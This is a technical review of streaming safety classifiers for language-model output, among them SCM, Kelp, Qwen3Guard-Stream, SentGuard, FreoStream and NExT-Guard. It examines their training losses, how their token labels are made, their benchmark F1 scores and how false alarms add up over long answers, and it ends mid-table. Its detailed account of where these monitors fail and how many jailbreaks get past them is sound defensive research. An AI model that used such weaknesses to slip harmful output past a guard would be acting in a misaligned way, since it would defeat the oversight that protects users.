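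$L_{\text{tok}}$ and $L_{\text{hol}}$ are cross-entropies for the token labels and the whole-answer label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third term ties the two scorers together through a logical rule, which is that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\big(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot \max_t c_t\big).$$

Suppose the second scorer gives the answer a probability of 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. The bracket is then $1 - 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ and the loss is 1.27. If one token's score rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The token scorer thus learns from the complete answer during training, though it must later work without it.

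Li, Sheng and colleagues also want the rule to hold in reverse, so that a benign answer has no harmful tokens, but the formula does not enforce this. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is 0.1 and one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.01. The term should therefore mainly push the monitor to raise more alarms. The 7B results are consistent with this, since adding the term raised recall on harmful answers from 92.4 to 97.2 per cent and lowered precision from 99.0 to 97.1 per cent.

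SCM stops an answer once it has found $k$ harmful tokens. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91, and the researchers chose four. SCM's formula counts all the harmful tokens so far, whether or not they are adjacent, although Li, Wu and colleagues describe the rule in their paper on Kelp as requiring four consecutive tokens. Requiring consecutive tokens would work poorly on FineHarm, because words like "the" and "of" count as benign even in the middle of a harmful sentence.

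The count never resets, however, so isolated errors add up. With one false alarm per thousand tokens and independent errors, SCM would stop about 0.2 per cent of harmless 500-token answers but 57 per cent of harmless 4,000-token answers. Tests on FineHarm would reveal little of this problem because its benign answers average about 216 words and its harmful ones about 416, which gives long harmless answers little weight.

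The three sizes of SCM reached macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9 on FineHarm's test set and stopped harmful answers after 18 per cent of the tokens on average. Li, Sheng and colleagues also trained a plain Qwen2.5-7B classifier on complete answers and ran it on partial ones. It caught 98 per cent of the harmful answers but stopped 37 per cent of the benign ones. Its macro F1 was 78.6, compared with 97.5 for the SCM of the same size.

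This comparison shows that a post-hoc guard, which is trained on complete texts, can judge partial texts poorly, so an operator can't simply rely on its verdict at every token. This doesn't refute the claim behind NExT-Guard, which is about what such a guard's hidden states contain, not about its verdicts.

### Kelp: labels for whole answers only

Li, Wu and colleagues published Kelp at ICML 2026 under a new name, *PlugGuard*. Kelp adds a network with 20 million parameters to the writing model. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream carry information from earlier tokens only through the hidden states of the language models they run on. Kelp also keeps its own memory, a vector $s_t$ that it updates at every token.

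A learned projection first compresses the hidden state into a shorter vector $\hat{h}_t$. Kelp then computes two gates, $z_t$ and $k_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, a candidate $\tilde{s}_t$ for the new memory, and a mixture of the old memory and the candidate:

$$z_t = \text{sigmoid}(\hat{h}_t W_z + s_{t-1} U_z + b_z), \qquad k_t = \text{sigmoid}(\hat{h}_t W_k + s_{t-1} U_k + b_k),$$

$$\tilde{s}_t = \tanh\big(\hat{h}_t W_h + (k_t \odot s_{t-1})\, U_h + b_h\big), \qquad s'_t = (1 - z_t) \odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{s}_t.$$

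The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$. The gate $k_t$ controls how much of the old memory goes into the candidate, and $z_t$ controls how quickly the candidate replaces the old memory. For example, if one entry of the memory is 0.2 and its candidate value is 0.9, the entry becomes 0.76 when $z_t$ is 0.8 but only 0.27 when $z_t$ is 0.1. Kelp can therefore react quickly to a clear sign of harm and slowly to an ambiguous one. A summary of the user's prompt supplies the starting value $s_0$.

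Li, Wu and colleagues derive these updates from a differential equation for how risk changes over time. The result has the form of a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for sequences, with one addition. Kelp extends the latest change a little further,

$$s_t = s'_t + \Delta t\,(s'_t - s_{t-1}),$$

to anticipate rising risk. When Kelp runs on live text, $\Delta t$ is $1/2048$, so this step adds only about 0.05 per cent to each change. It can contribute very little to Kelp's performance. A final linear layer turns $s_t$ into a risk score.

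Li, Wu and colleagues train the classifier to judge every token from one label per answer, using a loss they call anchored temporal consistency. Cross-entropy applies only to the first ten tokens, which should be safe, and the last ten, which should match the answer's label. Two further terms shape the scores of the unlabelled tokens in between. One penalises the average change between neighbouring tokens, to keep the score from fluctuating. The other penalises falls in the harmful score, because an answer that has already become harmful should not count as safe again. The printed formula for this last term penalises rises, which contradicts the description and is probably a misprint.

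The anchor at the start is based on the assumption that answers rarely turn harmful immediately. To test this, Li, Wu and colleagues had the language model Kimi-K2 find the first harmful word in each answer. That word was within the first ten tokens in only 1.25 per cent of cases.

As described, the loss does little to determine where in the middle the score should rise. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same loss whether it happens at token 40 or token 200, and whether it is gradual or sudden. Kelp has to learn the right place from patterns across many answers. For example, if phrases about hacking occur often in harmful answers and seldom in safe ones, the network can learn to raise the score when they appear.

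Kelp stops an answer at the first token it classifies as harmful, so a brief jump in its score can cut off a harmless answer. In an ablation, a test in which they removed parts of the system, the researchers trained Kelp's recurrent network on the last token alone and tested it on answers to WildGuard prompts. Its F1 was 0.84 when they judged each answer by its last token, but 0.51 when they judged an answer harmful if any token was classified as harmful. With the full loss, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.83. The full loss did not help a simpler classifier without memory, whose F1 under the any-token rule fell from 0.50 to 0.41 on the same answers.

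Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on StreamGuardBench, a benchmark they built from the protected models' own answers. They ran prompts from four safety datasets through ten open models, five text-only and five that also accept images, to produce 268,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Kimi-K2 labelled most of the answers. In an earlier trial, its labels matched human judgement in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for WildGuard's own classifier. The creators of S-Eval, one of the four datasets, supplied the labels for answers to its prompts.

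Kelp reached a single-alarm F1 of 0.83 on the WildGuard prompts and 0.92 on S-Eval when protecting Qwen3-8B. The first version of the paper claims an average lead of 15.61 per cent over earlier guards, and the abstract of *PlugGuard* claims 22.80 per cent over earlier streaming guards.

Part of Kelp's lead over the post-hoc guards comes from its training data. Kelp was trained on the training split of StreamGuardBench, while guards such as LlamaGuard3 were tested as released. When the researchers fine-tuned LlamaGuard3 on the same data, its single-alarm F1 on the WildGuard prompts rose from 0.56 to 0.89, above Kelp's 0.83. On S-Eval, Kelp still scored well above the fine-tuned LlamaGuard3, at 0.92 against 0.79. Kelp's added network is 400 times smaller than LlamaGuard3, so roughly matching it is still a good result.

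### Who makes the token labels?

Fang and colleagues object to token-level annotation as "prohibitively expensive and inherently subjective", and describe all three monitors as trained on it. The papers behind the monitors give a different picture:

| Monitor | Labels for whole answers | Labels for tokens | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | human annotators and voting Qwen models | simulated continuations and a judge model | reference labels; annotations used to set the 85 per cent threshold |
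| SCM | WildGuard's labels and a vote of three moderation tools | a language model for sentences, a part-of-speech rule for words | inspection of three labelling methods |
| Kelp | mostly Kimi-K2 | none | checks on Kimi-K2's labels |

None of the three teams paid people to label its training data token by token, so the objection about expense, as Fang and colleagues state it, does not apply to these monitors. Qwen3Guard-Stream's token labels took a lot of computing time to produce, SCM's required a grammatical rule and one pass of a language model over each answer, and Kelp used no token labels.

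The objection that token labels are subjective is stronger. The Qwen team wanted to test how soon its guard detects harm, but found that annotators often disagreed about individual tokens. The team therefore asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence instead, and dropped the answers on which they still disagreed.

Automatic labeling methods apply a fixed convention rather than settle such disagreements, and the conventions differ. In the answer about the colleague's email account, the Qwen team's method would label every token from the fake login page onward as unsafe, including the closing warning. The part-of-speech rule would mark "Send", "fake", "login" and "page" but not "her" or "a", and might leave the warning unmarked. A classifier trained on the Qwen team's labels therefore learns whether an answer has become harmful, while one trained on part-of-speech labels learns which words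 belong to harmful sentences.

It isn't clear that token labels help much. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp on FineHarm without its token labels, using the hidden states of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B model. Kelp reached a macro F1 of 97.6 with its single-alarm rule, against 97.5 for SCM-7B, which had used the token labels and fine-tuned the whole model. The 0.1 difference is too small to show an advantage for Kelp, but the result shows that a trained streaming guard can match SCM on SCM's own data without token labels. FineHarm's test set closely resembles its training set, though, so token labels might still help on less familiar text.

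Kelp and NExT-Guard both learn from whole-answer labels, so comparing their results can't show the benefit of doing without token labels.

Fang and colleagues also argue that token-supervised guards judge by isolated keywords, which they call overfitting. The Qwen team tried to prevent this by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" in its prompt data, so that the guard would not associate the shared wording with harm. SCM's labels could encourage keyword judgements because they mark every content word in a harmful sentence. Kelp's loss has no token labels to encourage this, but Kelp may still learn to rely on keywords that are common in harmful answers.

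### Guards that change the target

Several guards from 2026 respond to the limits of judging single tokens in an unfinished answer.

*SentGuard* checks whole sentences without stalling the stream by holding text back in a buffer. While the user reads one sentence, the guard checks the next and the language model writes the one after that.

The researchers trained SentGuard on StreamSafe, a set of 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut answers at sentence ends and annotated each partial answer with what the text is doing, how strong the evidence of harm is, which categories of harm it involves, and a final state of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". From harmful answers they took more cuts near the first unsafe sentence, where the label changes. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write out these annotations, first on complete conversations and then on a combination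 of complete and partial ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}, \qquad \lambda = 4.$$

The partial answers therefore count four times as much as the complete ones. This weighting addresses the weakness that Li, Sheng and colleagues found in classifiers trained only on complete texts.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and flagged 7.41 per cent of safe answers at some point. On the WildGuard test set, it caught 88.7 per cent within two sentences, compared with 52.8 per cent for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, at similar false-positive rates of 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. On Safe-RLHF, its false-positive rate was 15.2 per cent. The two sentences are counted from the start of the answer, not from the first harmful passage, so a guard also gets credit for stopping an answer before anything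 harmful has appeared. Part of SentGuard's lead may therefore come from reacting to suspicious prompts and openings.

StreamGuard, the forecasting guard from *Predict, Don't React* (and no relation of StreamGuardBench), makes such anticipation its aim. Its target is an expected value,

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(x,\; y_{\le t} \oplus R)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the answer so far, $R$ is a possible continuation and $H$ measures the harm in the completed answer. The share of harmful continuations in the Qwen team's first labelling step is an estimate of the same kind of quantity. But the Qwen team turned that share into a yes or no, and then used a judge model to discard the cases in which the harm lay only in the future.

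The two targets differ most at phrases such as "here are the steps". In the invented example, 95 per cent of the continuations from this point are harmful. A forecasting guard can stop the answer there, before the user has read any instructions, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to let the phrase pass. However, forecasting can also stop harmless answers. If a guard stops every answer with an expected harm of 0.6, and each completed answer is either harmful or harmless, four in ten of the answers it stops at that value would have been harmless. The right forecast also depends on the model writing the answer. A model that usually refuses may follow "Sure," with a safe alternative, while an uncensored model follows it with the recipe.

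*FreoStream* adds a second check to a token classifier, which is Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B with some further training. When the classifier flags a token, a version of the same model with an adapter (a small set of added weights) writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue. It then reasons about the text and the prediction together and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

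The adapter learned this from examples written by other models. The researchers cut off answers at random points and had GPT-4o summarize the likely continuation and write a safety argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each summary with the real continuation, and the researchers discarded the summaries that did not match.

In tests on GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-5 judging the outcomes, the original Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B wrongly blocked 28.4 per cent of the sensitive but harmless cases, and FreoStream blocked 7.2 per cent. The share of successful jailbreaks fell from 17.2 to 12.5 per cent. The second opinion accounts for almost all of the drop in wrongful blocks, since without it FreoStream still blocked 28.7 per cent of the harmless cases. It can't explain the drop in successful jailbreaks, because requiring two verdicts can only reduce the number of alarms. Without the second opinion, slightly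 fewer jailbreaks succeeded (12.0 per cent).

The improvement against jailbreaks must therefore come from the classifier's further training. *FreoStream* attributes it to a method that extracts safety knowledge from the reasoning examples. The method computes two gradients, which are the directions in which the weights should change. One, $g_r$, comes from the reasoning examples and the other, $g_s$, from token-level safety labels. It keeps only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$ and adds it to $g_s$:

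$$g = g_s + \lambda_1 c\, g_s = (1 + \lambda_1 c)\, g_s, \qquad c = \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}.$$

The right-hand side is always a multiple of $g_s$, so the reasoning examples change the size of each step, and could even reverse it, but never add a component in any other direction. For example, if $g_s = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (0.5, 2)$, then $c = 0.5$, and with $\lambda_1 = 1$, the value the researchers used, the update is $(1.5, 0)$.

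A simpler explanation is that the classifier improved because it saw more safety labels, some of them for prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The ablation can't rule this out. Without the method, 17.1 per cent of jailbreaks succeeded, almost the same as with the original guard, which suggests that the ablated version had no further training. The right comparison would be a classifier trained on the safety labels alone. Those labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which had learned from labels made by other Qwen models.

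## How detector outputs become benchmark scores

Fang and colleagues compare NExT-Guard with other guards on six tests, three made of user prompts and three of model answers. Each text has a single label, so they count a text as flagged if a streaming guard raises an alarm anywhere in it. They then compute F1 for the unsafe class. This score depends not only on the guard but also on who labelled the texts, how many of them are unsafe and how long they are.

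### The six tests

Fang and colleagues name the datasets but do not give the sizes or unsafe shares of the splits they used. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine post-hoc guards on four of the same datasets and published the datasets' counts in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The Aegis2.0 sizes come from *AEGIS2.0*, by the dataset's creators at Nvidia, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025).

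| Test | Guard judges | Source of labels | Texts | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | prompts | human annotators | 359 | 65% |
| Aegis2.0 | prompts | majority vote of human annotators | 1,984 | depends on the rule for unclear cases |
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | authors wrote every prompt to be harmful | 100 | 100% |
| SafeRLHF | answers | safety annotations in a preference dataset | 2,000 (sample) | 50% |
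| BeaverTails | answers | human annotators | 2,000 (sample) | 55% |
| Aegis2.0 | answers | human vote, then three language models | about 1,000 | depends on the rule for unclear cases |

Aegis takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations between people and language models. The annotators labelled whole conversations, so the labels don't show whether the prompt or the answer was harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore used only the entries without an answer.

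Aegis2.0 also began with labels for whole conversations. Twelve annotators judged the conversations, with at least three assigned to each, and they agreed about 74 per cent of the time. The majority vote became the prompt's label. If the vote was "safe", the answer got the same label. If it was "unsafe", the answer might still be a harmless refusal, so Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on the answer's label.

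Under this procedure, a harmless-looking prompt can be labelled "unsafe" because it drew a harmful answer, which a guard in the prompt test never sees. Ghosh and colleagues chose the three models and their instructions by how well the models' verdicts matched those of WildGuard, a post-hoc guard that is also evaluated in the NExT-Guard comparison. A guard whose verdicts resemble WildGuard's therefore has an advantage on these answers.

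The share of Aegis2.0 that is unsafe depends partly on how researchers count unclear cases. Annotators could mark these cases "Needs Caution", and Ghosh and colleagues count them as safe in their experiments, although they say that a cautious operator could count them as unsafe. Other researchers add their own rules. For example, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) treats a prompt as unsafe if its annotators split evenly.

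BeaverTails has 33,400 manually labelled test answers, all written by Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Few researchers use all of them. *WildGuard* (2024), whose test settings the Qwen team generally follows, uses a sample of 3,021 to save cost, and Liu and colleagues drew 2,000. SafeRLHF reuses BeaverTails's prompts and provides two answers from Alpaca models for each, along with a comparison of the two. Liu and colleagues describe their 2,000 SafeRLHF answers as a random sample, yet exactly 1,000 are unsafe. A random draw from an evenly divided set would give that count only about 2 per cent of the time. They may have balanced the sample, in which case the full test set could have a different unsafe share.

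The tests also share sources. Aegis, Aegis2.0 and BeaverTails draw at least some of their prompts from HH-RLHF, and SafeRLHF gets them through BeaverTails. Only SimpleSafetyTests is separate. A guard that handles HH-RLHF prompts well can therefore do well on five of the six tests, so the six results are weaker evidence than results from six unrelated tests.

The answers come mostly from older models, which matters because a guard's score can vary with the model that wrote the text. When Liu and colleagues tested guards on answers from ten models, LlamaGuard3 had an F1 of 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling. These subsets contain only 69 and 37 answers, respectively, and the share of unsafe answers probably differs between them, so some of the gap probably doesn't reflect how well the guard detects unsafe answers.

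### Prompt tests and answer tests

Half of the comparison consists of prompt tests, in which the guard reads the user's request. The request is complete before the language model writes its first token, so there is no output to interrupt and a post-hoc guard is at no disadvantage. A high score on these tests shows that a guard recognises harmful requests, which is useful to an operator who wants to refuse them, but it doesn't measure how well the guard stops harmful output.

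A harmful request doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Of the 17,368 prompt-answer pairs in Aegis2.0, 5,200 contain refusals that Ghosh and colleagues generated because the original answers included too few. A monitor that flags every conversation about bombs would correctly flag "How do I build a bomb?" in the prompt test, but it would also wrongly flag "I can't help with building a bomb" in the answer test.

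The answer tests are closer to the task, but they give each whole answer a single label. A guard that raises its alarm at the last token, after the user has read everything, therefore gets the same credit as one that stops the answer at the first dangerous sentence. A guard also gets full credit for flagging a harmless word near the beginning if the answer later becomes harmful.

### Strict and loose mode

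The benchmarks have no counterpart to Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", so the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives two scores. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The verdicts themselves stay the same, yet the F1 of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen can change by more than 15 points:

| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0, prompts | 86.1 | 82.5 |
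| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF, answers | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails, answers | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| Aegis2.0, answers | 86.1 | 86.4 |

Neither mode is better in general. Strict mode gains 15.4 points on Aegis but loses 12.5 on OpenAI Moderation, which has 1,680 prompts, 522 of them unsafe, and is not among the six tests.

A small example explains the reversal. Suppose a test has 40 clearly unsafe prompts, 20 disputed ones and 40 clearly safe ones, and a guard sorts all 100 correctly into these groups. If the annotators labeled the disputed prompts unsafe, strict mode gets an F1 of 100. Loose mode catches 40 of the 60 unsafe prompts with no false alarms, and gets 80. If the annotators labeled the disputed prompts safe, loose mode gets 100, and strict mode gets 80 because 20 of the 60 prompts it flags are false alarms.

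The Qwen team also concludes from its results that safety policies differ between benchmarks. Aegis's policy is stricter than OpenAI Moderation's. Other guards' rankings change too, as WildGuard-7B beats LlamaGuard3-8B by 89.4 to 71.5 on Aegis but loses by 72.1 to 79.5 on OpenAI Moderation. A ranking of these two guards based on only one of the benchmarks would reflect its annotators' policy.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, labels differ more across datasets for prompts than for answers. The Qwen team suspects that some datasets label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them unsafe so that they are blocked before the model answers. This difference matters less for answers, because the text that might do harm is already there.

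The choice of mode also affects the averages. On seven English prompt sets, the Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, using the better mode for each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival guard. An operator has to choose a mode before seeing the correct labels, so the single-mode averages are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar traffic. An operator with some labelled texts could still pick the mode that fits its policy. On the seven answer sets, using strict mode throughout would lower the average by only 0.3 points.

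### A guard that always says "unsafe"

An F1 score needs a baseline, because a high number is easy to get on some test sets. F1 can also be written with counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct alarms}}{\text{unsafe texts} + \text{alarms}}.$$

Consider a rule that flags every text without reading it. If a share $p$ of $N$ texts is unsafe, the rule raises $N$ alarms, of which $pN$ are correct, so

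$$F_1 = \frac{2pN}{pN + N} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The rule scores 67 when $p = 0.5$. Based on Liu and colleagues' counts, it would score 67 on SafeRLHF, 71 on BeaverTails and 79 on Aegis, but only 47 on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe.

Several published F1 scores are lower than the always-unsafe rule's. The loose mode of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen scores 76.0 on Aegis and 64.2 on SafeRLHF. LlamaGuard3-8B falls below the rule on Aegis, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, with 71.5, 45.2 and 67.9. This comparison assumes that the Qwen team's splits have about the same unsafe shares. The guards are still far more useful than the rule, which would block every answer. They score lower because F1 doesn't count safe texts correctly let through, and on a test with many unsafe texts, a missed one lowers the score more than a false alarm does.

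Flagging one more text that is unsafe with probability $r$ adds an average of $2r$ to the numerator of the F1 formula and $1$ to the denominator, which raises the score if $2r$ exceeds the current F1. A guard with an F1 of 0.80 therefore scores higher on average if it also flags a text with more than a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe. A researcher who tunes a threshold for F1 on such a test will end up with a guard that stops many texts it scores as more likely harmless than unsafe.

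SimpleSafetyTests is the extreme case because all 100 of its prompts are unsafe, so $p = 1$ and the always-unsafe rule scores 100. False alarms are impossible, so precision is always perfect and F1 depends only on recall $R$, as $2R/(1+R)$. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen's strict-mode score of 99.5 means it caught 99 prompts, and its loose-mode score of 97.4 means it caught 95. The test can reveal a guard that misses blatant requests, but it can't distinguish an accurate guard from one that flags everything.

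In the NExT-Guard comparison, Fang and colleagues average the three prompt scores without weighting them by size, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests make up a third of the average, as much as the far larger set from Aegis2.0. They show the always-unsafe baseline in a chart comparing backbone layers but leave it out of their main results.

### One alarm in a long answer

Let $q$ be the probability that a streaming guard raises a false alarm at any one token of a harmless answer, and suppose that the tokens are independent. The guard stays silent at one token with probability $1-q$ and at all $T$ tokens with probability $(1-q)^T$. If a single alarm stops the answer, the false-positive rate for whole answers is

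$$1 - (1-q)^T.$$

A guard with a per-token error rate of one in 10,000 ($q = 0.0001$) stops 4.9 per cent of harmless 500-token answers and 18.1 per cent of harmless 2,000-token answers. To stop only 1 per cent of harmless answers, it can err on about one token in 50,000 for 500-token answers and one in 200,000 for 2,000-token answers.

Real errors cluster because neighbouring hidden states share most of their context. A guard that wrongly flags one word of a murder scene will probably flag the next few as well. The average number of false-alarm tokens per answer stays at $qT$, but these tokens are concentrated in fewer answers. If they come in independent runs averaging ten tokens, a 2,000-token answer has 0.02 runs on average, and the guard stops about 2 per cent of such answers instead of 18.

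However the tokens depend on one another, the rate for whole answers lies between $q$ and $qT$. For 2,000 tokens, that range is 0.01 to 20 per cent. Assuming independence gives a pessimistic estimate, close to the upper limit. An operator cannot derive the real rate from per-token accuracy and has to measure it on whole answers of realistic length.

Errors can also concentrate on certain subjects. Suppose that a guard wrongly flags one token in 100 in toxicology answers, which make up 1 per cent of all answers, and never errs elsewhere. The average is again one token in 10,000. At 500 tokens the guard stops almost every toxicology answer and nothing else, so it stops about 1 per cent of answers overall, and longer answers barely raise that rate. The overall rate is much lower than in the independent case, but a toxicologist could hardly use the system.

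False alarms that accumulate over tokens raise recall as well as the false-positive rate. A harmful answer contains many harmless tokens, and a false alarm at any of them counts as a correct detection when the test has one label per answer. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of $q = 0.0001$ per token, a guard with no ability to detect harm would still flag 18 per cent of harmful answers of 2,000 tokens. If the harmful answers in a test are longer than the safe ones, these false alarms raise a streaming guard's F1.

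### When harm is rare

The test sets in the comparison are at least half unsafe wherever the counts are known. Most operators see far less harm than that. Take a guard with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, first on a balanced test set and then on traffic in which one answer in a thousand is harmful:

| | Balanced test set | One harmful answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
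| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 50 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 92.3 | 3.5 |

About 95 per cent of alarms are correct on the test set, but fewer than 2 per cent are correct in deployment. For half of the alarms in deployment to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate must fall from 5 to 0.09 per cent. A single-alarm guard with independent errors and 500-token answers could then raise only one false alarm in about 550,000 tokens.

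Whether 1.8 per cent precision is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. An operator may accept alarms on 5 per cent of all answers if each one only triggers a second, slower check. But if an alarm cuts off an answer mid-sentence, nearly every interruption will be a mistake.

F1 on a balanced set says little about which guards could meet such a requirement. Three guards with an F1 of 84 could look like this:

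| Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.6% | 84 |
| 84% | 16% | 84 |
| 98% | 35% | 84 |

The first might be usable with a higher threshold. The third would interrupt a third of all harmless answers.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A fairer comparison sets each guard's threshold so that all of them flag the same small share of safe texts, then compares recall. Na (2026) argues for this measure in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, using LeanGuard, a post-hoc guard with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard is a bidirectional encoder that gives its verdicts in one pass. It is compared mainly with GuardReasoner-1B, a language model with 1.24 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Both were trained on the same 127,465 examples, but LeanGuard was trained only on the verdicts, not the reasoning.

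LeanGuard and GuardReasoner-1B have similar average F1 scores across 13 test sets, which include Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. LeanGuard scores 82.90 (averaged over three training runs) and GuardReasoner-1B scores 82.05. But with thresholds that allow a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, LeanGuard detects 44.8 per cent of the harmful texts, while GuardReasoner-1B detects only 10.1 per cent.

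Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's confidence, which is close to 0 or 1 for most texts. If 3 per cent of the safe texts and most of the unsafe ones all score 0.99, any threshold low enough to catch most of the harm also flags that 3 per cent of safe texts, which is too many false alarms. Overconfidence is common among post-hoc guards. Liu and colleagues found that LlamaGuard, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100 per cent confidence.

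The size of the gap depends on how one gets a score from a guard that writes text. Na used the probability of the word that states the verdict, measured after the reasoning was complete, and lists this choice among the study's limitations. By then the reasoning may have largely determined that word. Averaging scores over several chains of reasoning might rank the texts more finely. The two guards also differ in architecture and earlier training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

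*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows the cost of a strict threshold for a single guard. The researchers set the false-positive rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured recall on 105 requests that the model had answered:

| False-positive rate on WildChat | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 24% | 62% | 68% |

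The false-positive rate also depends on the safe texts used to measure it. A fine-tuned version of the guard reached a recall of 89 per cent at the 1 per cent setting. At the same threshold, its false-positive rate was 9.4 per cent on XSTest, whose safe prompts are worded like harmful ones. An operator who sets the threshold on everyday chats should therefore expect more false positives on sensitive subjects.

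To isolate the effect of reasoning on LeanGuard's F1, Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model once with reasoning and once with verdicts alone. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na suggests that judging safety may not need step-by-step reasoning, or that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward it. The result is consistent with either explanation, since a harder benchmark might show a benefit that these don't.

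LeanGuard matches GuardReasoner-1B even when limited to 512 tokens of each text, which favours the second reading. Na attributes this to most public benchmarks containing short texts or putting the decisive content early. Such texts also do little to test whether a streaming guard can catch harm that comes late in a long answer.

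## What the reported F1 gains consist of

Fang and colleagues report a higher average F1 for NExT-Guard than for any guard they compared it with. Their comparison includes post-hoc guards such as LlamaGuard3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen, and three trained streaming guards (SCM, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream).

| Guard | Average F1, three prompt tests | Average F1, three answer tests |
|---|---|---|
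| NExT-Guard | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Best post-hoc guard | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Best trained streaming guard | 84.4 | 77.0 |

The best guard of each kind may differ between the two columns. Fang and colleagues cite these results to support their claim that streaming guards don't need token-level training.

NExT-Guard leads the trained streaming guards by 6.4 F1 points on prompts and 7.3 on answers. The lead on answers comes entirely from one test, SafeRLHF. The lead on prompts nearly disappears if Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe.

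### One test supplies the lead on answers

The best trained streaming guard on answers is Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream. The three tests contribute very unequally to NExT-Guard's lead over it:

| Answer test | NExT-Guard's F1 minus Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream's |
|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | +25.1 |
| BeaverTails | −3.4 |
| Aegis2.0 | +0.2 |
| Average | +7.3 |

On SafeRLHF, NExT-Guard scores 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream scores 63.7. NExT-Guard leads on the average of all three tests, but without SafeRLHF it averages 82.1 and Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream averages 83.7. NExT-Guard's lead would grow to about 13 points without BeaverTails and about 11 without Aegis2.0.

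Sampling error can't explain a 25-point gap, but it matters for the smaller gaps on the other two tests. If BeaverTails has 2,000 answers, just over half of them unsafe, an F1 near 85 has a standard error of about 0.8 points. NExT-Guard's 3.4-point deficit on BeaverTails is therefore probably real, while its 0.2-point lead on Aegis2.0, which has only about 1,000 answers, is well within sampling error. Sampling error could also account for much of its 1.6-point deficit in the two-test average. On these two tests, NExT-Guard performs about as well as a trained streaming guard or slightly worse.

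Matching trained guards would still be a useful result for NExT-Guard, which needs no token-level labels, but it would not support the abstract's claim that NExT-Guard outperforms them.

The SafeRLHF score is also odd compared with the BeaverTails score, since the two datasets share prompts and have similar answers. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, every guard scores 15 to 26 points lower on SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails, including small and large guards from several companies and both modes of Qwen3Guard. NExT-Guard scores higher on SafeRLHF (88.8) than on BeaverTails (about 81).

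### The parent guard in strict mode

NExT-Guard classifies text with a weighted sum of about 32 features, computed from the hidden states of its parent guard, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. If it scored higher than the parent's own verdicts, that sum would be using the hidden states better than the parent does. That would be surprising, because the parent's verdict is based on the whole text.

Fang and colleagues give the parent an average of 84.4 on prompts, which is 6.4 points below NExT-Guard. However, their scores for it lie close to the Qwen team's loose-mode scores, which count "controversial" texts as safe:

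| Prompt test | Parent in the NExT-Guard comparison | Qwen team, loose mode | Qwen team, strict mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 75.0 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
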